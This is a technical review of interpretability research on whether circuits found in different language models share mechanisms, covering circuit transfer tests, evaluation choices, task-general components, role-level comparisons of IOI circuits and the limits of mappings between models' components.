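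The paper's main statistic, transfer efficiency, is based on the gain in accuracy from adding edges from one band's circuit to the edges common to all five prompt sets. It is the average gain on the other bands divided by the gain on the circuit's own band, and it was 81% in Pythia-70m and 93% to 97% in the other models. The test seems to have added all of the circuit's edges outside the common set, although the paper's definition includes only those unique to one band. The gains equal the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit, and the same researchers found that unique edges contribute almost nothing. Transfer efficiency would then be a rescaled measure of each circuit's accuracy on the other bands.

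In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the final token with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The researchers take this as causal evidence that the bands share internal representations. It is weaker evidence about how the model finds the answer, because the swaps worked best late in the network, where the final position may already contain the answer. Swapping it in would then work even if the model had computed the two answers differently.

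Transfer also depends on circuit size. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on the two rarer bands got 92% of prompts right on the two more common bands, while circuits found on the more common bands got only 72% right on the rarer ones. The rare-word circuits had an advantage because they were larger and contained many of the common-word circuits' edges. The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, where rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency between bands was again high, at 94% to 99%.

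### A task with two known mechanisms

These tests might have found no functional difference because they can't detect one. To rule this out, the researchers built a task in which a model has to use two mechanisms. The first token of each prompt is a cue. With one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the final token and copy what followed it. With the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table of token pairs that it memorised during training.

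They trained ten small four-layer transformers on this task, and seven learned both rules. Before running any search, they disabled the attention heads in the last three layers, then separately disabled the MLP blocks in those layers. In six of the seven models, disabling the heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLP blocks impaired the memorised answers but not copying. This confirmed two separate mechanisms without relying on circuit discovery.

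ACDC and the same follow-up tests then detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average edge Jaccard of 0.789, while circuits for different rules had 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. Circuits transferred almost perfectly between runs on the same rule, but their accuracy on the other rule's prompts was 58% in a choice between two answers. Adding the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

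This is good evidence that the tests can detect a large difference in mechanism, but weaker evidence that they can detect a subtle one, since the two rules depended on different kinds of components and the models were tiny. The circuits also don't distinguish between token positions, so two mechanisms that used the same edges at different positions could look identical. Reruns had a Jaccard overlap of 0.79 in these small models but only 0.385 in Pythia-1.4b, so no fixed Jaccard value can separate one mechanism from two.

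### What stays intact during scoring

All the accuracies above come from edge-level evaluation, which leaves the selected edges intact and corrupts every other edge. Many studies instead use source-level evaluation, which leaves all of a component's outgoing edges intact, including those the search rejected, if the component has at least one selected edge.

Suppose head A can send its output to heads C and D and to the model's output, and the search selected only the edge A → C. Edge-level evaluation corrupts the other two edges, but source-level evaluation leaves all three intact, so it scores a larger circuit than the search found.

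The evaluation method can greatly change a circuit's measured accuracy. When only the edges common to all five prompt sets were left intact, Pythia-1.4b got about 12% of the copying prompts right. Evaluating the same edges at the source level raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points and Pythia-70m's by 22. The full circuits have less room to improve than these common edges, which perform poorly by themselves.

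Source-level evaluation can also hide differences between circuits. If one circuit contains A → C and another contains A → D, it leaves the same edges of A intact in both, so they may get identical scores. That's reasonable when a researcher claims only that head A matters, but the scores can't support a claim about where A sends its output. Scores for two models' circuits are comparable only if both circuits were evaluated in the same way.

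### Components that matter for every task

In the copying experiments, the circuits differed even though the mechanism was probably the same. The opposite error is to infer a shared mechanism for the task from similar circuits. In a small example from Méloux and colleagues, four edges appeared in more than 80% of the greater-than circuits. One of these edges runs from head 9.9 to the output, and 9.9 is also one of the name movers for IOI.

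Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied this more systematically in five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3 4B. They used six tasks, including IOI, two-digit addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest scores. They built the task's circuit from the components that were in this top 10% for at least half the prompts.

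The researchers scored the components with EAP-IG and, separately, with relevance patching (RelP), which resembles EAP but changes the rules for computing gradients. They also repeated everything with individual MLP neurons instead of whole heads and MLP blocks. To test whether a circuit was specific to its task, they zeroed its activations and compared the resulting loss in accuracy on that task with the average loss from disabling the other tasks' circuits.

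| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by disabling the task's own circuit (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The component circuits were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, disabling another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as disabling the task's own circuit. The circuits did contain important components, since disabling them reduced accuracy far more than disabling random components of the same types. The results were similar when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros.

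Neuron circuits were much more specific but less consistent, with few neurons recurring across prompts for the same task. Choosing smaller units is therefore not a simple fix when comparing models.

MLP blocks explain much of the overlap between component circuits. They made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. The top 10% of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components is about 23 components, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. If two circuits each consisted of 23 MLP blocks, they would share at least 20, for a Jaccard index of at least 20/26 = 0.77, whatever the two tasks were.

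In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern largely unrelated to any particular task. Li and Subramani see this overlap as preliminary evidence of general-purpose machinery, though they haven't analysed what the MLP blocks do.

The scoring method also affects how much two tasks appear to share. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. RelP circuits overlapped less across tasks and were somewhat more specific, but this doesn't show that RelP is better, because disabling its circuits did only slightly more damage than disabling random components. The average difference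 was 11% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 56% for EAP-IG.

If a researcher runs EAP-IG on two models and finds mostly MLP blocks in both circuits, the circuits might be similar because both models use MLP blocks for many tasks, or because EAP-IG tends to score MLP blocks highly. In either case, circuits found with the same method for an unrelated task would also be mostly MLP blocks in both models.

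### One faithful circuit for two tasks

Even a highly faithful circuit may combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by running one search on an equal mix of prompts from two tasks. One pair of tasks was addition and entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the object in one of them. The search used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges.

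| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Even mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit can work on both because each edge's score is averaged over the mixture. An edge that scores 0.8 on addition and 0 on entity binding averages 0.4, which may still be high enough to keep it in the circuit.

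The mixed circuit's edges support this explanation. Of these edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Because all three circuits have the same number of edges, the mixed one contains 43% of the addition circuit. It is equally faithful on addition, so over half of the addition circuit's edges were apparently unnecessary for that task.

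The same thing could happen within a single task if a model handles some prompts differently from others. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. They tested each variant's circuit on another variant's prompts, and vice versa, for 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. The median Jaccard index for edge overlap was 0.54 when both transferred and 0.45 when neither did, so overlap was a poor guide to transfer.

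These transfer failures contrast with the copying results, where circuits worked well across word bands. This is probably because changing the words doesn't change the task's structure, while the variants often did. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Some of the smaller failures may be noise from the search. Rai and colleagues allowed for chance variation in the test prompts, but this doesn't measure how much a circuit would change if they reran the search.

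Finding one faithful circuit in each model doesn't show that each model uses a single mechanism. One model might handle every prompt the same way while the other uses two mechanisms that the search merges into one circuit. Testing each circuit separately on every type of prompt may not reveal this, since the mixed circuit above passed on both tasks. The researcher also has to run a separate search on each type and test whether the resulting circuits work on the other types.

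### Controls for comparing two models

The most basic control is to repeat the search in both models with new prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least five runs for models of a billion parameters or more. Researchers should also compare runs on the same model, using the same measure they use between the two models, to see how high a score they could reasonably expect.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose two models have exactly the same mechanism and every edge in one has a known partner in the other. Each search picks up any given edge with probability a in the source model and b in the target model, independently of the others. By the formula used for random circuits, the expected rerun similarities are a/(2 − a) and b/(2 − b), and the expected similarity between the models is

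ab / (a + b − ab)

If a is 0.75 and b is 0.57, the rerun similarities are about 0.6 and 0.4, and the similarity between the models is about 0.48. A researcher who expected identical mechanisms to score 1 would wrongly conclude that more than half of the circuit differs. This is only a rough guide, because real edges aren't equally likely to appear or independent of each other. Still, it shows that the similarity between models should be judged against the similarity between reruns.

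With repeated runs, researchers can also discard edges that rarely recur. The table shows how often an edge would survive two rules for doing this, assuming independent runs.

| How often a single run finds the edge | Found in at least 2 of 3 runs | Found in at least 4 of 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 19% |
| 30% | 22% | 3% |

The stricter rule removes nearly all the edges found in 30% of runs and keeps most of the reliable ones. But the middle row shows a risk with redundant edges. If ACDC keeps one of two such edges in half the runs and the other in the rest, the rule will probably discard both, even though the circuit needs one of them. Researchers should therefore measure faithfulness at the edge level again after filtering, and relax the rule if faithfulness falls sharply.

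The third control is a circuit for an unrelated task, found with the same method and at a similar size. Suppose the IOI circuits of two models have a similarity of 0.60. If the source model's IOI circuit and the target model's addition circuit have a similarity of 0.55, most of the resemblance has little to do with IOI. A similarity of 0.15 would make the case for a shared IOI mechanism much stronger. Because the task may still depend on general-purpose components, it is better to report the similarity with and without them than to simply delete them from the circuits.

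Repeating the comparison with a second search method would help show whether a resemblance comes from the models or from the first method. None of these controls replaces the transfer test, which gave the clearest evidence that different copying circuits did the same job. A researcher can run any circuit on any set of prompts within one model, but must decide which components correspond before running a circuit from one model in another.

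## How can circuits be compared when their components have no counterparts?

In two separately trained models, a label such as "head 3.5" (layer 3, head 5) doesn't refer to the same component, so researchers can't compare circuits by counting the components they share. They can compare properties that don't depend on head numbers, such as how deep in the network a circuit lies or which roles its heads perform. These comparisons are coarser, and two circuits can look similar on them while working differently.

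### Why a head has no partner

Head numbers are arbitrary because the model adds up the outputs of all the heads in a layer. If layer 3 has 12 heads and x is the residual stream entering it, the layer's attention output is

head 0(x) + head 1(x) + … + head 11(x)

An attention layer adds up its heads' outputs, so the order of the heads doesn't matter. Swapping heads 3.5 and 3.8, along with all their weights, wouldn't change the model's behavior. GPT-2 small has 12! possible orders in each of its 12 layers, which makes about 10^104 equivalent ways to number its heads.

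As Trott points out, nothing in training favours the same numbering of components in two models, even if they share an architecture and data. Suppose a circuit uses four of the 12 heads in a layer, and someone randomly shuffles that layer's heads in a copy of the model. The two models still compute the same thing, but if heads are matched by number, the circuits would share only 1.33 of those heads on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.2.

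Differences in size make components harder to match. Pythia-410m has 24 layers and Pythia-160m has 12, so their layers don't correspond one to one. A function that one head performs in the small model may also be spread over several heads in the large one, or one head may perform two functions. MLP blocks are slightly easier to match because each layer has only one, but they still have no obvious counterparts in a model of a different depth.

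### Trott's five axes

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, since individual neurons don't match up between brains. They compare cell types instead, by function, timing, connections and gene expression. Trott adapted this idea to language models and proposed five axes along which two circuits might correspond. The table illustrates each axis with the name-mover heads in the IOI circuit.

| Axis | What the circuits would share | Example |
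|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Both models have heads that copy the remaining name |
| Positional | Location, either absolute or relative to the model's depth | The heads lie about four-fifths of the way through both models |
| Developmental | The point in training when components appear | The heads appear after a similar number of training tokens |
| Relational | Connections to other components | The heads respond to S-inhibition heads in both models |
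| Configurational | A region or shape in the space of weights or activations | The heads' weights lie in the same region of that space |

To count as the same, two circuits must at least perform the same function, which Trott regards as probably the only axis on which they must agree. Agreement on the other axes strengthens the case. Induction heads, for example, match across models on every axis except the configurational one, for which Trott cites no evidence.

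Trott argues that researchers would need such a scheme even if they could search every new model automatically, because they would then have many separate circuits and would still need a vocabulary for describing how these resemble each other.

To try out the scheme, Trott studied 1-back heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. The score of head h on a sentence of n tokens is its average attention to the preceding token:

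R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2, …, n

Here A_h(i, i − 1) is the head's attention weight from token i to token i − 1. Trott computed this on English stories for four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained nine times with different random seeds.

In all four model sizes, the heads developed strong 1-back attention after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Its growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are only limited evidence that the curves are similar in detail, because any two curves that rise once at about the same time and then level off will correlate highly. Larger models differed slightly, with an earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak.

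The heads' position in the model was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest 1-back head formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others, and across model sizes the heads tended only weakly towards the middle layers. If a function this simple has no fixed location, a difference in location is poor evidence that two models use different mechanisms. However, Trott measured only where the heads attend and didn't test what they contribute to the models' predictions.

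### Depth and type of component

Relative depth puts models with different numbers of layers on one scale. For layer l of a model with L layers, counting from zero, it is

relative depth = l / (L − 1)

In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 (relative depth 0.64–0.73) and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10 (0.82–0.91). In a 24-layer model, these depths correspond to layers 15–17 and 19–21. A researcher can also compare the two models' depth profiles, which give the share of a circuit's components in each quarter of the network.

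Some agreement between profiles is unavoidable. Any S-inhibition head that feeds a name mover must be in an earlier layer, so once we know that one group feeds the other in a second model, finding them in this order adds no information.

The shares of heads and MLP blocks in a circuit are equally easy to compare, but they need a baseline. MLP blocks make up 11% of the components in Pythia-1b and 6% in Pythia-410m, so even random circuits would have nearly twice the share of MLP blocks in Pythia-1b. Dividing the share in the circuit by the share in the model gives a fairer comparison. Since some search methods favour MLP blocks on every task, the shares in a circuit for an unrelated task are a useful second baseline.

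### Which tasks share components?

Researchers can also compare how much the circuits for different tasks overlap within each model. They can measure this overlap because a head number refers to the same head in every circuit from that model. If the addition circuit shares many heads with the subtraction circuit and few with the IOI circuit in one model, the same may be true in the other. Comparing these patterns requires matching the tasks across models, but not the heads.

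Suppose the pairwise overlaps between the circuits for three tasks are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 in the source model and 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1 in the target. The correlation between the two sets of overlaps is almost exactly 1, although the overlaps in the target are mostly lower. This tolerance for lower overlaps is helpful because noise in the search generally reduces them, and may reduce them more in one model than in the other.

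Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, made a comparison of this kind between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which both have 12 layers of 12 heads. They used 12 tasks, several of them variants of one another. Their search method works as follows:

1. For each task, take 100 examples and write five paraphrases of each.
2. Compute how the model's loss on each paraphrase changes with its weights, and average this gradient over the five paraphrases.
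3. In each layer, take the attention heads and the MLP weights separately, and use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these gradients.
4. Score each head or MLP weight matrix by its share of those directions, multiplied by how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way across examples.

The directions also allow a comparison between tasks. If the directions for one component span similar spaces on two tasks, the component probably does similar work on both. With the directions for tasks s and t as the columns of U_s and U_t, the overlap is

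‖U_sᵀ U_t‖² / min(r_s, r_t)

where r_s and r_t are the numbers of directions, and the double bars mean squaring every entry of the matrix and adding them up. The overlap is 1 if one space contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The researchers grouped the tasks by similarity within each model and got nearly the same groups:

| Group | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing numbers | Greater-than with years, with prices | Same |
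| Subject-verb agreement | Three datasets | Same |
| Recalling facts | A capital's country, a person's country | Same |
| Gender | Gender bias, gendered pronouns, a person's profession | Gender bias, gendered pronouns |
| On their own | IOI, Colored Objects | IOI, Colored Objects, a person's profession |

This agreement can be measured by counting pairs of tasks that share a group. Eight pairs share a group in GPT-2 small, and six of those eight, with no others, do so in Pythia-160M, so the Jaccard index for pairs is 6/8 = 0.75. Also counting the pairs that are in separate groups in both models would raise the figure to 64 out of 66, or 0.97. Zhang and colleagues compared the groups without computing either figure.

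The result is weaker than it sounds because four of the six shared pairs each consist of two variants of the same task, such as greater-than with years and with prices. Almost any method would group these together in almost any competent model. The tasks in each of the other two pairs also have similar kinds of answers (countries in one pair, "he" or "she" in the other). Showing that the groups reflect mechanisms would require checking that they don't appear when tasks are grouped only by the similarity of their prompts and answers.

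Within the groups, the two models differed considerably. Zhang and colleagues labelled a component "universal" if it mattered for most tasks. In GPT-2 small, universal heads filled layers 0 to 2. In Pythia-160M, layers 0 to 4 had no labelled heads, and the universal ones were mostly in layers 9 and 10. The greater-than task relied mainly on two heads in GPT-2 small (9.1 and 10.7). In Pythia-160M, it involved five heads in layers 5 to 8 and an MLP component near the output.

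To check these labels, the researchers restricted the residual stream to the directions belonging to a set of components and measured how much the logit difference rose. They compared each rise with the effect of random sets of the same size. The checks worked far better in GPT-2 small:

| Set of components | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Significant rise on all 12 tasks (0.86 to 4.51) | Marginally significant rise on one task (0.18) |
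| Specific to IOI | Rise of 0.67 on IOI | No measurable effect on IOI |
| Specific to greater-than | Rises of 0.32 and 0.40 on the two versions | Rises of 1.01 and 0.19, only the first significant |

The evidence that universal heads "moved" from early to late layers is thin, since the Pythia heads labelled universal barely passed the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noisier gradients in Pythia are partly responsible. Even in GPT-2 small, the two greater-than heads were less specialised than the paper's text suggests. The text reports no notable effect on the other ten tasks, but the paper's table shows a significant fall of 0.50 on IOI.

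### Comparing roles

Role-level comparison is based on what each component does. Researchers label each attention head by what it attends to, what it writes to the output and what happens when they disable it, and then compare the labels between the models.

Take two invented IOI circuits, with these numbers of heads in each role:

| Role | Source: heads | Source: share | Target: heads | Target: share | Smaller share |
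|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Induction | 2 | 0.17 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 12 | 1.00 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The simplest score is the Jaccard index for the sets of roles. The circuits have three roles in common and four in total, so it is 3/4 = 0.75. A second score also takes the number of heads into account:

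role-share overlap = Σ min(a_r, b_r)

where a_r and b_r are the shares of role r in the two circuits. It is 1 if every role has the same share in both circuits and 0 if they have no role in common. Here it also comes to 0.75, by coincidence. Both scores are illustrations rather than established measures for comparing circuits.

With so few roles, a high score is easy to get. The source has all four roles, so any target with three of them would have a role-set Jaccard of 0.75, whichever one was missing. Even if each circuit had three of the four roles at random, the average score would be 0.625. The score is more informative when the list includes roles that neither circuit needs to have, such as successor heads.

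The second score can fall just because one model divides a job among more heads. If the target had 6, 4, 2 and 3 heads, it would differ from the source only in having twice as many name movers, but the overlap would drop from 1 to 0.85. Weighting each head by its effect on the output would solve this, because two heads with half the effect each would together count as much as one head with the full effect.

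Neither score shows how the roles connect. For that, one can draw a role graph, in which all heads with the same role become a single node. The source's role graph has four edges, leaving out those from the input:

- duplicate-token → S-inhibition
- induction → S-inhibition
- S-inhibition → name mover
- name mover → output

If the target has the last three, the edge Jaccard is again 0.75. But suppose its induction heads feed the name movers directly and have no edge to the S-inhibition heads. The first two scores don't change, because the target still has the same three roles in the same proportions, but the edge Jaccard falls to 2/5 = 0.40. This score too is only an illustration, but it can detect a change in the algorithm that comparing roles alone would miss.

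Merging heads by role can also produce a graph with paths that the model lacks. If induction head A feeds S-inhibition head B, and only a different S-inhibition head C feeds the name movers, the role graph shows a path from induction to name mover although the model has no such path. The role graph can even contain loops, for example when an early head feeds a head with another role, which feeds a later head with the first role. A researcher should therefore check important paths in the original circuit.

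### How much do the known roles explain?

Tigges and colleagues published a stronger version of role-level comparison for IOI. They measured how much of the computation runs through heads with the expected roles, rather than counting the heads. They divided the algorithm into three steps and worked backwards from the output.

| Step | Heads with the expected role | What they act on | How a head earns the label | Share explained |
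|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the name | Name movers and copy-suppression heads | Output | Scores above 10% on a test of copying or copy suppression | Above 70% |
| Directing attention | S-inhibition heads | Name movers | Removing its position information shifts the name movers' attention towards the repeated name and lowers the logit difference | Generally above 50% |
| Detecting the repeated name | Induction and duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads | Has an above-average score for one of these attention patterns, confirmed by inspection | Generally above 50% |

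Copy-suppression heads attend to earlier tokens that the model already expects to predict, and lower their scores. At each step, the researchers used path patching to measure how every head influences the logit difference through the next group of heads. The ratio is

share explained = Σ |effect of head h|, over heads with the expected role / Σ |effect of head h|, over all heads

As an invented example of the first step, let two name movers have effects of 2.0 and 1.0, a copy-suppression head 0.6, and two unclassified heads 0.5 and −0.4. The share is 3.6/4.5 = 0.80. Without absolute values, the unclassified heads would nearly cancel out and the share would look like 3.6/3.7 = 0.97. (The formula follows the paper's appendix. The main text describes the ratio in terms of disabling whole groups of components, which could give different values if heads compensate for one another.)

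The ratio can be computed without pairing heads across circuits, and any number of heads can fill a role. If a model used an unfamiliar algorithm, more of the effect would come from unclassified heads and the ratio would fall. The researchers computed it for Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, leaving out Pythia-70m because it doesn't learn the task. They tested every checkpoint of Pythia-160m after the circuit had formed and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. The ratio was high in all the models tested and stayed fairly level throughout training, even when individual heads changed roles.

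The circuit in Pythia-160m, the smallest of these models, has no duplicate-token heads, while the circuits in the others do. Induction heads can send the same signal, so the model doesn't need duplicate-token heads. The invented target above, with its zero in the last row, resembles this case.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components in the circuit was 0.72 for IOI and for subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Pythia comes in only six sizes between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The trend is therefore plausible but well supported only for greater-than. Tigges and colleagues attribute it to more heads taking on the same roles in larger models. If so, models that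 use the same algorithm will have different numbers of heads in each role.

These results are the best evidence here that models of different sizes solve IOI in the same way, but the models could still differ considerably. A share just above 50% means that almost half the measured effect at that step comes from heads with other or unknown roles. The denominator includes only attention heads, so the ratio also leaves out any contribution from MLP blocks. All Pythia models have the same training data and nearly the same design, so the study can't show whether the algorithm would appear in another model family.

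### How far can one trust the labels?

Whether a head gets a role label depends on a cutoff. The 10% cutoff for name movers is low, since GPT-2 small's name movers score above 95% on the same copying test and an average head in that model scores up to 20%. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but say that using the same ones at every checkpoint still allows a fair comparison. They also required that disabling a head lower the logit difference, which rules out heads that copy names but don't help. Still, a head in one model could just pass the test while a similar head in another just fails, and the role would then seem to be missing from the second model.

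Zhang and colleagues tested how much their component labels in GPT-2 small depended on the thresholds used to assign them. Lowering the threshold for "universal" by 20% changed the labels of 36 of the 168 components, and raising it by 20% changed 16. The same changes to the other four thresholds changed the labels of at most three components. At the default thresholds, this analysis labelled no components as specific to one task, although the main results list several for IOI. The two analyses presumably used different settings. Comparing such labels between models would be risky without repeating the comparison at several thresholds.

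The list of roles is another weak point because it usually comes from the source model. A researcher who looks for GPT-2 small's seven IOI roles in a new model can find at most those seven. Adding a category for unlabelled heads at least shows when some heads fit none of the listed roles. If the invented target had ten unlabelled heads besides its 15 labelled ones, the role-share overlap would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. The role-set Jaccard, counted over named roles only, would stay at 0.75 even if the ten heads carried out a different algorithm.

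Whether heads in two models appear to share a role can also depend on how the role is named. GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads help in Pythia, because both names are already likely predictions and the heads lower the one that has appeared most often. The general behaviour is the same in both models, so the heads share a role if they are labelled "copy suppression" but not if they are labelled by their effect on IOI. Reporting both the behaviour and whether it helps or hurts performance avoids having to choose between these labels.

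### One role, different signals

Even when there are good reasons to assign two heads the same role, they may use different information to carry it out. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found that even a single head can use different information on different prompts. They traced a separate circuit for every prompt and recorded which earlier components send information to each head and what they send.

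Their method, ACC++, starts from the score that decides how much a head attends from token d to token s. With x_d and x_s as the residual stream at these tokens, and Ω as a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights, the score is

x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σ σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

The right-hand side splits the score into channels. In channel k, the head responds to direction u_k at the token it attends from and direction v_k at the token it attends to, and σ_k sets the channel's strength. A candidate signal is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one of these directions. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated effect and removes them one at a time until the attention weight drops below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and ACC++ repeats the process for the heads that produced them.

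The researchers applied this to IOI prompts with two orders of names, where the right answer was the first name in some prompts and the second in others. They also varied the wording in 15 ways. They then measured the Jaccard overlap between the circuits for different prompts, counting two edges as the same only if they used the same channel.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear clusters, one for each order of names. Head 9.9 was a name mover in both, but the signals it received at the final word in the two clusters had a negative cosine similarity, on a scale from 1 for vectors pointing the same way to −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. When the answer came second, head 9.9 responded to a signal that four other heads had added to it, which Franco and colleagues interpret as "second item in a parallel pair", whereas it responded to more general cues about parallel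 or repeated structure when the answer came first. A role graph would miss this difference because it would show the same name mover in both cases.

These may not be two separate mechanisms. Wang and colleagues found that the signal for IOI in GPT-2 small mainly carries the position of the repeated name's first occurrence. Swapping the names changes that position, so a single mechanism that passes on positions would also send different, perhaps even opposite, signals for the two name orders. One could test this by patching the signal from one order into a prompt with the other. If the mechanism is the same, head 9.9 should switch to the wrong name.

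Franco and colleagues also traced IOI circuits in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The table gives each model's average circuit size and the share of signals for which a language model could write a description that fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random examples.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per circuit | 85 | 76 | 87 |
| Edges per circuit | 154 | 147 | 215 |
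| Signals examined | 13,406 | 15,316 | 22,223 |
| Interpretable signals | 63% | 50% | 31% |

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have circuits of similar size, but the circuits vary with the prompt in different ways. Pythia's circuits formed many small clusters that followed the prompts' wording rather than the order of names. This again compares patterns within each model, but across prompts instead of tasks. It suggests a difference that counting components would not reveal and that a comparison using a single template could easily miss.

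The lower figures for Pythia and Gemma may reflect how well the language model describes their signals rather than how meaningful those signals are. The researchers call its interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive. ACC++ also doesn't trace what causes an MLP block to send a signal, so a comparison could miss differences further upstream.

In mGPT, a multilingual model, the researchers found that the IOI circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese reuse many components but often send different signals through them. The circuits clustered first by the order of names and then by language.

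All these comparisons of individual signals were within one model. A signal is a direction in the residual stream, and directions don't correspond between two separately trained models, just as head numbers don't. The cosine similarity between a signal in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M is therefore not meaningful by itself, even though both models use vectors of length 768.

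## Can a mapping between the components of two models be learned or computed?

Role labels let researchers compare circuits without pairing individual heads. A mapping between heads would be more useful, because researchers could use it to translate the source model's circuit into heads in the target model and test it there. But a mapping with enough freedom can make any two circuits appear to match, so a match is evidence of a shared mechanism only if the mapping was constrained enough that a match could have failed.

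### Free pairing always finds a perfect match

Suppose the source circuit has four heads. Heads A and B both feed head C, C feeds head D, and D feeds the output. The target circuit also has four heads, but they form the chain P → Q → R → S → output.

There are 4! = 24 ways to pair the heads, and each gives every head a partner. The node Jaccard is therefore always 1, even if the pairing matches D, at the end of the source circuit, with P, at the start of the target circuit. Two circuits of 26 heads, the size of the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, have about 4 × 10^26 pairings, all of which also score 1. If the circuits differ in size, the best pairing reaches the upper limit set by their sizes, so in both cases the score gives no information about what the heads do.

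Edges are harder to match. Each circuit above has four edges, and the number they share depends on the pairing:

| Shared edges | Edge Jaccard | Number of pairings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2 |

No pairing scores 1, because C receives input from two heads and no head in the target does. Counting edges therefore reveals a difference that counting nodes misses. The best pairing scores 0.60 but the average is only 0.17, so searching for the best pairing inflates the result. A fair baseline would apply the same search to random circuits with the same numbers of heads and edges.

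Restricting the pairing in advance reduces this inflation. Suppose A and B are in the source's first layer, C and D are in later ones, and the target's heads are in four successive layers. Only two of the 24 pairings keep the heads in layer order. Both score 0.60, so in this case the researcher can't raise the score by choosing between them.

A stronger test is to fit the pairing on one task and keep it fixed for another. If each model has 144 heads and each circuit for the second task has ten, an arbitrary pairing would match 0.7 heads on average. Matching six would be good evidence for the pairing, even though it only measures node overlap, because the second task wasn't used to fit the pairing. The two tasks must share some heads for this to work, since the first task gives no basis for pairing heads it doesn't use.

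### More flexible maps have the same problem

A mapping can be any function that translates the internal states of one system into those of another, not just a one-to-one pairing of components. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses such functions to test whether a network implements a given algorithm, and notes that the answer is always relative to the chosen alignment.

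Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm if the mapping function can be arbitrarily complex. They also showed this in practice on the IOI task. Their test translates a model's hidden state into the algorithm's variables, replaces one variable's value with its value from another prompt, translates the result back, and checks whether the model now gives the answer the algorithm predicts. With non-linear maps, untrained Pythia models passed almost perfectly, even though they can't do the task.

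The proof doesn't apply if the map has to be linear, but requiring a linear map means assuming that models encode information linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough later in training. The complexity of the map needed for a match may therefore be more informative than the match itself.

### Learning a map from source scores to target scores

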